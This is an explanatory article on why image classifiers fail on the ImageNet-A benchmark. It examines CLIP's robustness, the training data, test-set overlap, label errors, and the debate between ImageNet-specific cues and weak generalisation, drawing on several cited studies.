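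CLIP scores 77.2% on ImageNet-A, slightly higher than its 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the ImageNet score covers all 1,000 classes. A more informative comparison is with a ResNet-101 that scores 77.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 4.47% on ImageNet-A (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*). The gap between the networks is wider because the ResNet-101 makes errors similar to those of the ResNet-50 models used to select ImageNet-A's images. CLIP also received larger input images.

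Radford and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features, using ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, about the same as EfficientNet-L2's accuracy without self-training. On ImageNet-A it fell by 1.9 points to 75.3%, although accuracy on the two datasets usually rises together.

CLIP beat the best earlier models on five of seven natural test sets, but not on ImageNet-A, where Noisy Student scored 84.9% in the same comparison. Noisy Student's 800-pixel input may have given it an advantage, since many of the objects in ImageNet-A are small. On ObjectNet, CLIP led 72.3% to 68.5%.

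Later models built on the same idea. *CoCa* (2022), from Google, trains a network to write captions as well as match them to images. *Perception Encoder* (2025) uses contrastive training alone, on a larger scale, and reports better zero-shot recognition than the previous best models, which were trained on Google's private WebLI and JFT-3B datasets.

### Is it the captions or the pictures?

CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in its captions, its training loss and its pictures, and any of these could explain its scores. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested them separately. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They could then train the same kind of ResNet-50 on the same pictures, either with the texts by CLIP's method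 or with the usual class labels:

| Training | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Texts, all photographs | 31.5% | 3.0% |
| Labels, 30% of the photographs | 29.3% | 2.5% |
| Labels, 40% of the photographs | 33.8% | 2.8% |
| Labels, all photographs | 48.7% | 3.8% |

The networks in the two middle rows are the fairest comparison, because they are about as accurate on ordinary photographs as the network trained on texts. They also match it closely on ImageNet-A. Starting with the text network from OpenAI's finished CLIP didn't help much either, and ImageNet-A accuracy stayed at about 3%.

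ImageNet-A is a poor test of this question, though. These networks are all well below the accuracy at which scores on it begin to rise, so a real benefit from language might not have shown up. Fang and colleagues left it out of their main averages because scores bend upward at that point. Their conclusion rests on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and two sets of drawings and other renditions, where language supervision didn't increase effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise finds no effective robustness in CLIP models trained on these ImageNet captions.

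Fang and colleagues then tried to get CLIP's robustness without a language model. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. They first trained a network to recognise altered copies of the same photograph, without using the captions. Next, they trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose titles or descriptions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The network scored 35.7% on ordinary ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Both were more robust than ImageNet-trained networks of the same accuracy.

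Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the distribution of its training pictures. The wording of the class descriptions didn't explain it in more than a hundred experiments, some of which surrounded the class name with random words, and contrastive training on ImageNet's own pictures didn't explain it either. Captions help indirectly, because they let researchers use varied pictures without having anyone label them.

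This result is convincing about language, but "distribution" includes the subject, framing and quality of the photographs. YFCC differs from ImageNet in all three, and the experiment doesn't show which of them matters. Radford and colleagues found that the mix of subjects can make a large difference. They trained one CLIP model on YFCC and another on an equally large part of their own collection. The two did about equally well on average, but classifiers built on the YFCC model's features scored 47.4% at identifying birds and 31.4% at identifying cars, while those built on the other model's features scored 35.3% and 50.3%. They suspect that the YFCC photographers took more pictures of birds.

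### Does more data help?

Taori and colleagues found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a network's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness about the same. More data of the same kind can still raise a network's ImageNet-A score by improving its ordinary accuracy.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues compare several CLIP models that all use the ViT-B/32 design. LAION-400M is a public collection of captioned web pictures, about as large as OpenAI's:

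| Training pictures | Number | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection | 400 million | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| LAION-400M | 413 million | 62.9% | 21.6% |
| LAION without near-duplicates | 200 million | 62.1% | 21.7% |
| LAION, chosen for closeness to six test sets | 100 million | 62.8% | 21.6% |
| LAION, stricter removal of similar pictures | 100 million | 52.2% | 16.7% |

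The number of training pictures explains little of the rise in accuracy. Removing half of LAION made no difference on ImageNet-A, because the removed pictures were mostly repetitive. Even a quarter of LAION was enough when the researchers picked the pictures closest to ImageNet's test sets, although this isn't a practical method because it relies on knowing the test pictures in advance.

The model trained on OpenAI's collection and the one trained on LAION have the same design and almost the same ordinary accuracy, but the OpenAI model scores 10 points higher on ImageNet-A. The most likely reason is that the collections contain different pictures, although the training runs may also have differed in details. But the LAION model does better on a test set of sketches, scoring 49.4% to the OpenAI model's 42.3%.

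### The size of the network and its input

Models trained on the same data can score very differently. CLIP ViT-B/32 gets 31.4% on ImageNet-A, while CLIP ViT-L/14 got 71.3% in tests by Taesiri and colleagues. OpenAI trained both on the same 400 million image-text pairs, and both take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels. ViT-L/14 is a larger network, and it also divides the image into 256 patches instead of 49. A distant dragonfly that fills one patch in ViT-B/32 covers about five in ViT-L/14. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the extra parameters and how much from the smaller patches.

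A larger input gives the model even finer detail. The version of ViT-L/14 that reached 77.2% was trained for one more epoch on 336-pixel inputs, which give 576 patches. The scores behind its 6-point lead come from different studies, so small differences in the test could account for some of it.

The larger CLIP model's higher score on ImageNet-A is expected, because it is also more accurate on ordinary photographs, at 75.0% compared with 63.4% for CLIP ViT-B/32. This is consistent with what Radford and colleagues report, which is that the size and architecture of their CLIP models don't affect effective robustness, meaning robustness beyond what accuracy on ordinary photographs predicts. The training data matter more when ordinary accuracy doesn't explain the difference. An ImageNet classifier with the same ViT-B/32 design scores 75.8% on ordinary photographs, well above CLIP ViT-B/32, but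 only 9.6% on ImageNet-A.

The rise to 90% required both varied training pictures and a network that could make out small objects. Noisy Student gained 34 points from additional photographs and the training method built around them, but its network already scored 49.6% without them. A small network trained with CLIP's method scored about three times as high as an ImageNet classifier with the same design, but only reached 31%.

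### Were the test photographs in the training data?

ImageNet-A's photographs came from public websites, and models like CLIP train on pictures from the web, so their training data could include the test photographs or very similar ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues looked for near-duplicates by comparing the features that a CLIP model computes for each picture. Only 5 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 photographs had a near-duplicate in the web-scraped dataset LAION-400M, so memorising all five would add 0.07 percentage points to a model's accuracy. ImageNet's own training set contained near-duplicates of 10 of the photographs.

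Pictures that are merely similar could matter more. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did find that CLIP is more accurate on test photographs with close relatives in its training data. To see whether this explains its lead over ImageNet classifiers, they made LAION no more similar to the test set than ImageNet is. For every photograph in ImageNet-A, they found the most similar one in ImageNet's training set, and then removed every LAION picture that was more similar still:

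```
for each test photograph t:
    limit = similarity of t to its closest ImageNet training picture
    for each LAION picture x:
        if similarity(t, x) > limit:  remove x
```

They added ImageNet's training photographs to the 200 million LAION pictures without near-duplicates, then applied this method to the combined set. It removed only 138,852 pictures, because few LAION pictures are closer to ImageNet-A than ImageNet's own are. A new CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on the rest had an accuracy of 22.99% on ImageNet-A, compared with 23.33% before. The difference is about 25 photographs and may be due to chance, since removing pictures that resembled any one of the other test sets gave accuracies between 22.70% and 23.47%.

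For a set of sketches, the same procedure removed 8.3 million training pictures and lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%, so the method can detect an effect when there is one. When CLIP was trained without the pictures most similar to the ImageNet-A photographs, it still scored about five times as high on ImageNet-A as the ResNet-101, even though it was less accurate on ordinary photographs.

Similar pictures could still have helped in this experiment. After the removal, LAION contained about 1.1 million pictures that were just within the limit on similarity to an ImageNet-A photograph, compared with 139,000 in ImageNet. Many fairly similar pictures may be more useful than a few very similar ones, which is one way a large and varied collection could help.

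The retrained model also scored only 23%, so the result may not hold for models that score 80% or 90%. OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data, and as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out, outsiders have to rely on the company's own analysis of the overlap. For Noisy Student, Xie and colleagues removed ImageNet's validation photographs from JFT, but that wouldn't have removed the ones in ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A has been available for download since 2019, so newer models may have been trained on its photographs and labels.

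### What can the test still distinguish?

Guo's 103 classifiers include 67 trained with ImageNet's labels, 22 zero-shot models like CLIP, and 14 that first trained on up to billions of pictures and then learned ImageNet's classes. Each used its own recommended input size, so the ranking doesn't show which kind of training works best. The top score of 91.5% comes from 600 photographs, so its margin of error is about 2 points either way.

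The full set of 7,500 photographs can reveal smaller differences in accuracy than a subset can. Suppose two classifiers each score about 90%, and on 400 photographs only one of them is right. If they were equally good, each would be right on about half of those 400, and a lead of more than about 40 would be unusual. The test can therefore detect a difference of roughly half a point. With 600 photographs and the same rate of disagreement, the difference would have to be almost 2 points to be detectable.

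But wrong labels can still put the worse of two classifiers ahead. When Guo added the corrections that two AI models agreed on, the top classifier's score rose by only 0.4 points and the order of the 103 classifiers hardly changed. This is only weak evidence that the ranking is reliable, because the two models missed nearly all the label errors a person had found, and most of the 103 classifiers' scores are too far apart for a few corrections to reorder them.

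Chat models that accept pictures are harder still to compare with ordinary classifiers. When Volkov and colleagues corrected the labels of ImageNet's validation photographs, the accuracy of such models rose by 5% to 6%, but that of ImageNet-trained classifiers rose by at most 1.2%. Presumably the classifiers, unlike the chat models, had learned some of the dataset's labelling patterns from its training photographs. In an earlier study that Volkov and colleagues describe, trained annotators reviewed difficult photographs where GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and accepted its answer at least partly about half the time. If ImageNet-A's labels follow similar patterns, a chat model could score several points below a classifier that is no better at recognising objects.

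ImageNet-A is still useful for comparing weaker models. The five ViT-B/32 models trained on different collections scored between 16.7% and 31.4%, far below any limit set by the labels. Four of them had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the advantage of OpenAI's collection would have been hard to see there.

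## Is it overfitting to ImageNet or weak generalisation?

People use the phrase "overfitting to ImageNet" for different problems. Researchers have compared networks on the same 50,000 validation photographs for over a decade, so they may have tuned their designs to those photographs. Networks may also have learned cues from ImageNet's training photographs that don't hold elsewhere. Some people also use the phrase for weak generalisation, where a network recognises things poorly from rare angles or in rare settings, whichever dataset it learned from.

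Overfitting to the ImageNet validation set explains very little of ResNet-50's 2% accuracy on ImageNet-A. Learned cues and weak generalisation both contribute, and they often cause an error together.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, say that tuning is the conventional explanation for networks doing worse on new photographs, but their own results led them to blame weak generalisation to slightly harder pictures. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that reliance on learned cues is a general cause of such failures. Hendrycks and colleagues also mostly blame cues learned from ImageNet, but they mention rare kinds of complicated scenes as well, so they partly hold the weak-generalisation view.

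The three explanations predict different results for several tests:

| Test | If researchers tuned networks to the test set | If networks learned ImageNet's cues | If networks generalise weakly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs collected like ImageNet's | Newer networks lose much of their lead | Little change, because the cues still hold | A drop if the photographs are harder, with the same ranking | A drop of 11 to 14 points, with almost the same ranking |
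| Better networks trained on the same photographs | No gain on ImageNet-A | Little gain on ImageNet-A | A large gain on ImageNet-A | A rise from 2% to about 50% |
| Networks with equal ImageNet accuracy but different training pictures | No clear prediction | Large differences on unusual photographs | Similar accuracy | 36% and 66% on ObjectNet |
| Animals on backgrounds that mislead CLIP | No clear prediction | ImageNet-trained networks do fine | Every network does worse if the photographs are harder | ResNet-50 loses 15 points |

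### Did researchers tune their networks to the test set?

Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 to find out. They took Flickr photographs uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's and paid crowd workers to pick out the ones that showed each class. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. They then chose ten photographs per class, 10,000 in all, with selection frequencies that matched those of ImageNet's validation photographs.

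They split the change in a network's error rate $L$ into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here $S$ is the old test set and $D$ is the distribution of photographs it was drawn from, while $S'$ and $D'$ are the new test set and its distribution. The first part is the effect of tuning, because a network tuned to $S$ does better on it than on other photographs from $D$. The second is the effect of the difference between the two distributions. The third is chance, which rarely exceeds one percentage point with 10,000 photographs.

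Recht and colleagues compared dozens of networks, because one network's drop doesn't show how much comes from tuning and how much from different photographs. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, ResNet-152's from 78.3% to 67.0%, and that of PNASNet, the best network they tested, from 82.9% to 72.2%. PNASNet's lead over AlexNet grew slightly on the new photographs, from 26.4 to 28.2 points, whereas it should have shrunk if it had come from years of tuning to the old ones. Across all the networks, each additional point of accuracy on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one.

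The only form of tuning this leaves possible is one that raised every network's score by the same amount, since all of them would then drop equally and the ranking would stay the same.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that much of the drop came from the way Recht and colleagues had matched the photographs. They matched them by the share of workers who picked each one, but only about ten workers judged each photograph, so this share was only an estimate. Suppose that workers pick clear photographs 90% of the time and unclear ones 60% of the time, and that 80% of ImageNet's photographs are clear but only 20% of Flickr's. If eight of ten workers pick a photograph, the chance that it is clear is 87% if it comes from ImageNet and 29% if it comes from Flickr. A Flickr photograph therefore tends to be less clear than an ImageNet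 photograph that the same share of workers picked.

When Engstrom and colleagues had about 40 workers judge each photograph, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. They estimated that the harder photographs explained 8.1 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy, leaving 3.6 ± 1.5 points. That remainder includes any effect of tuning and other differences between the photographs. The correction also weakens one of Recht and colleagues' arguments, because it lowers the slope to 1.01 ± 0.09. Newer networks keep their lead on the new photographs, but there is no longer clear evidence that the lead grows.

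A more direct test is to tune networks on the test set deliberately. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, 2026) trained each network with 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They then compared choosing the best combination on separate validation data with choosing it on the test data. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, using the test data raised the average score by only 0.08 to 0.18 points. The gains were larger on small language datasets, up to 2.8 points, but the ranking of the networks hardly changed on any of the five benchmarks.

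The experiment didn't include ImageNet, and choosing among 30 random combinations is a weak form of tuning. Researchers who spend years building on whatever scored well could overfit more. But even if all of the remaining 3.6 points came from tuning, the 90% that standard networks score on ordinary photographs would be only slightly too high, and about 80 points of the fall to 2% would still need another explanation.

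### Learning how ImageNet was labelled

Networks can overfit to ImageNet's labels even if nobody tunes them to the validation photographs. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ReaL labels, which allow several correct answers for a photograph. The researchers collected suggested labels from six networks. Where the networks and the original label didn't all agree, five people judged each suggestion.

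Among the less accurate half of the networks tested, each additional point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new labels, compared with only 0.51 among the more accurate half. Recent progress on ImageNet therefore included some gains that people wouldn't recognise as better answers.

Most of ImageNet's photographs of desktop computers also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are separate ImageNet classes. A classifier that recognised everything and named one of the correct classes at random would match the original label "desktop computer" only 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student, the self-trained EfficientNet, matched it 71.1% of the time. Beyer and colleagues conclude that the best networks have learned patterns in how ImageNet was labelled. Some of the advantage could also come from naming the most prominent object, which would be sensible in any dataset.

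Beyer and colleagues call this overfitting, but it is different from tuning to the validation set. The training photographs were labelled in much the same way, so a network can learn the quirks of the labelling in ordinary training. VGG-16, a much older network, already matched 60% of the "desktop computer" labels. These quirks are artefacts of ImageNet in the strict sense, but they can't explain much of the large drop in accuracy on ImageNet-A, where the students tried to keep only photographs that showed one of the 200 classes. Most of ResNet-50's errors there are like mistaking a squirrel for a sea lion, which no labelling quirk would make correct.

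### Shortcuts as a general explanation

Geirhos and colleagues argue that many failures of neural networks come from learning shortcuts. They define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails on a different kind of data, where the intended rule still works.

In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classifies new pictures with the same arrangement correctly, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes move to the other corners. It had learned the positions, and nothing in the training data showed that people cared about the shapes.

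Geirhos and colleagues also object to describing such networks as failing to generalise. Networks generalise very widely, for instance by labelling an abstract pattern "guitar" with high confidence, but fail to generalise ["in the intended direction"](Geirhos and colleagues). Some ImageNet-A errors fit this description well, such as the network labelling almost any cluster of thin lines "harvestman".

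This definition of a shortcut is too broad to test on ImageNet-A, though. ResNet-50 does well on ordinary test photographs and badly on these, so whatever rule it uses counts as a shortcut. Even a rule that recognised dragonflies by their wings and bodies, but only from the side, would count. To test the explanation, researchers need to name a specific cue and compare photographs with and without it.

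### Photographs that mislead CLIP

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison with real photographs in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. If ImageNet-A exposes cues that networks learned from ImageNet, CLIP's high score on it may only show that CLIP learned different cues. The researchers therefore looked for backgrounds that mislead CLIP.

The CounterAnimal dataset has 7,174 "easy" and 5,926 "hard" photographs of 45 animals, grouped by background. To build it, researchers downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, one of ImageNet-A's sources. They removed photographs that were wrongly labelled or in which the animal was mostly hidden or too small, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 points between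 backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the hard group.

CLIP recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 87.8% in the sky to 41.8% in trees. The table compares this model with some of the others that Wang and colleagues tested, ordered by accuracy on the easy photographs:

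| Network | Training pictures | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 59.56% | 39.24% | 20.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the groups | LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.90% | 63.31% | 17.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.44% | 66.07% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97% | 74.98% | 10.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.1 |
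| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.4 |

ImageNet-trained networks are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but the difference is small when the networks are equally accurate on the easy photographs. On the hard photographs, ResNet-50 beats the CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M by 2.8 points, and ConvNeXt-L beats the one trained on DataComp by 1.6. The largest lead among these pairs is 4.7 points, by ViT-B/16 over OpenAI's CLIP.

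Accuracy drops most for the model used to sort the photographs into easy and hard groups. AlexNet is less accurate than that model on the easy photographs but more accurate on the hard ones. Similarly, AlexNet was more accurate on ImageNet-Hard than the CLIP model used to filter its pictures.

The accuracy drops of the ImageNet-trained networks are more surprising. ResNet-50 loses 15 points, even though nobody chose these backgrounds to mislead it. It may have learned the same cues as CLIP. Most photographs of polar bears show them on snow, so a network could learn that association from almost any large collection. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about cows and grass, which go together because cows graze. A cue like this isn't an artefact of ImageNet, and using another dataset wouldn't necessarily remove it.

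The hard photographs may also be harder for reasons besides the background. A vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and may be partly hidden by branches. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise argues that for some CLIP models, reliance on the background can't explain the whole gap.

The choice of training pictures also matters. For CLIP ViT-B/16, going from 400 million LAION pictures to 2 billion only reduced the drop from 20.9 to 20.0 points. With DataComp and DFN, which are more carefully filtered, the drop was 16.1 and 14.4 points. Adding more pictures with the same associations evidently does little to weaken those associations. Matching pictures to captions doesn't help in itself either. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which most objects of a class appeared on a background of the same colour, it learned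 to rely on the background colour about as much as a network trained on ordinary labels did.

### Do different datasets produce different errors?

If networks learn cues from their datasets, CLIP should resist ImageNet's cues but have problems of its own. *From What to How* (2025) reports roughly this. CLIP was less easily misled than linear classifiers by spurious cues, including 50 that Neuhaus and colleagues had found in ImageNet. But it did much worse when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when the picture contained misleading text. An ordinary ImageNet classifier is trained without class names, so ambiguous names can't affect it.

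*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) offers a cleaner test by changing only part of the training. It compares 89 models on photographs with and without the usual spurious cues for each class. CLIP's effective robustness fell significantly when the researchers kept its image network fixed and trained only a last layer on ImageNet. The features were unchanged, so the loss must come from how the new layer combined them.

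When OpenAI trained CLIP's last layer on ImageNet's labels, the model's accuracy on ImageNet-A fell by only 1.9 points. If learning from those labels were enough to cause ResNet-50's failures, accuracy should have fallen much further. Most of CLIP's advantage over ResNet-50 is in its features, which training the last layer doesn't change.

The strongest evidence against ImageNet's cues as the main cause comes from networks trained only on ImageNet. TransNeXt-Base classifies about half of ImageNet-A correctly, even with 224-pixel inputs, after training on the same photographs of cows on grass and hummingbirds at feeders as ResNet-50. A better network may rely less on those cues because it recognises the animals more reliably, but then the cues mislead only networks that are already weak.

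### Does better ordinary accuracy carry over?

If networks simply find some photographs harder, any improvement on ordinary photographs should also help on harder ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with more than 3,000 trained models and several kinds of distribution shift. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against that on shifted data, using axes stretched near 0% and 100%.

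The points usually fell close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. On CIFAR-10, training for longer or on more photographs of the same kind moved a model along the line but seldom off it. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers, which just look up the most similar training pictures, followed the same line as neural networks, so a flaw peculiar to neural networks can't explain the pattern.

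Recht and colleagues show how a line like this could arise if photographs differed only in difficulty. Suppose the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and each network has a single level of skill $s$. With a suitable formula for the chance of a correct answer, a network's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

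where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Take a test set with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$. A network with skill 1.4 scores 83.9%, and one with skill 0.4 scores 61.1%. If $\mu$ rises to 0.5, their scores fall to 73.8% and 47.2%. Both networks lose accuracy, the weaker one loses more, and the ranking stays the same, much as on ImageNetV2.

The formula can also produce the steep rise in accuracy on ImageNet-A. Suppose a network with 90% ordinary accuracy scores 2% on a harder set. If both sets have the same spread of difficulty, a network with 97% ordinary accuracy scores only 7% on the harder set. But if ordinary photographs vary widely in difficulty ($\sigma=4$) and the harder ones are all equally hard ($\sigma=0$), the second network scores 66%. A filter that removes easy photographs would reduce the spread in this way, so weak generalisation and filtering together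 could raise accuracy from 2% to well over half without any cue.

A straight line doesn't prove that cues are unimportant, though. If all the networks learned the same cues, they could fail on the same photographs and still improve together. *Spuriosity Rankings* gives some evidence of this. Different models tended to depend most on spurious cues in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69.

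The pattern also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues tested networks on tissue slides from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. Networks that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new ones. The slides differed mainly in how the hospitals had stained and photographed them. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when noisy training data is combined with irrelevant features, models with higher accuracy on familiar data can do worse on shifted data.

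### Equal accuracy, different training pictures

The formula with a single level of skill implies that two networks with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs have the same skill, and so should do equally well on any harder set. But ResNet-50 and CLIP ViT-L/14, which are almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, score 36% and 66% on ObjectNet, an unfiltered set.

Ordinary ImageNet accuracy may understate CLIP's skill, because CLIP never learned ImageNet's labelling conventions. The version of CLIP with a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels removes most of that disadvantage. It is about as accurate on ordinary photographs as EfficientNet-L2 trained on ImageNet alone, but its accuracy on ImageNet-A is 75.3%, compared with 49.6% for EfficientNet-L2, even though EfficientNet-L2 uses much larger input images.

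These comparisons are the strongest evidence against the idea that networks generalise weakly whatever they train on. But they don't show that ImageNet's cues explain the difference. Web pictures include more dragonflies at odd angles and more on unusual backgrounds. A network that trains on them could improve because it relies less on the background, or because it has seen more of the angles that are rare in ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ruled out close resemblance between training and test pictures as the main explanation for CLIP's lead, but they left it to later research to find which features CLIP had learned.

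ObjectNet could help answer this question because its controls let researchers separate the effects of background, rotation and viewpoint. The total scores of 36% and 66% combine all three effects.

### Are the photographs hard for people too?

If the problem is difficulty in general, people should also find the photographs harder than usual. Recht and colleagues found a clear link between human agreement and network accuracy. They made two other versions of their test set from the same Flickr photographs, choosing ones that workers picked more often:

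| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Change in network accuracy compared with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| To match ImageNet's selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often picked in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers removed the wrong labels they found, so these differences mostly come from how easily the workers recognised the object. Choosing clearer photographs raised accuracy by almost 14 points without any change to the networks. People and networks therefore agree to some extent on which photographs are hard.

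Recht and colleagues also tested people on CIFAR-10, using the old and new pictures that were hardest for networks. On average, people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones, so the new ones seem to be harder only for networks. They didn't run this test on ImageNet.

The best comparison of people and networks on ImageNet-A is the test on ImageNet-A-Plus, which uses versions of the photographs with less background. Even with less background, both annotators scored below 80%, after getting at least 90% of ordinary photographs right, so some of the difficulty is in the photographs themselves. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp got only about half of the set right, so the photographs were much harder for a good network of the time than for people, though choosing photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong probably widened that gap.

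### When one error has two causes

ImageNet-A alone can't show whether a network's errors come from overfitting to ImageNet or from weak generalisation, because it contains only photographs that a network got wrong. For a misclassified dragonfly, for example, it has no second photograph of the same dragonfly on another background, or of a clearer dragonfly on the same background.

Suppose a network sees a dragonfly from the front, sitting on a round metal lid. From this angle the insect adds only 2 points to the score for "dragonfly", compared with 5 from the side. The lid adds 3 points to "manhole cover", so the network gives that answer. It would have been right if the lid hadn't been there, or if it had recognised the insect as well from the front as from the side, so the background and weak generalisation both caused the error.

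Fatima and colleagues' tests with pasted objects show that this happens often enough to affect a network's average accuracy. Shrinking the object lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 27 points, and moving the larger object to another class's background lowered it by 19. If the two changes acted separately, making both should have lowered accuracy by about 46 points, but it fell by 57. The other 11 points were lost only when the object was both small and on the wrong background, so neither change alone explains them.
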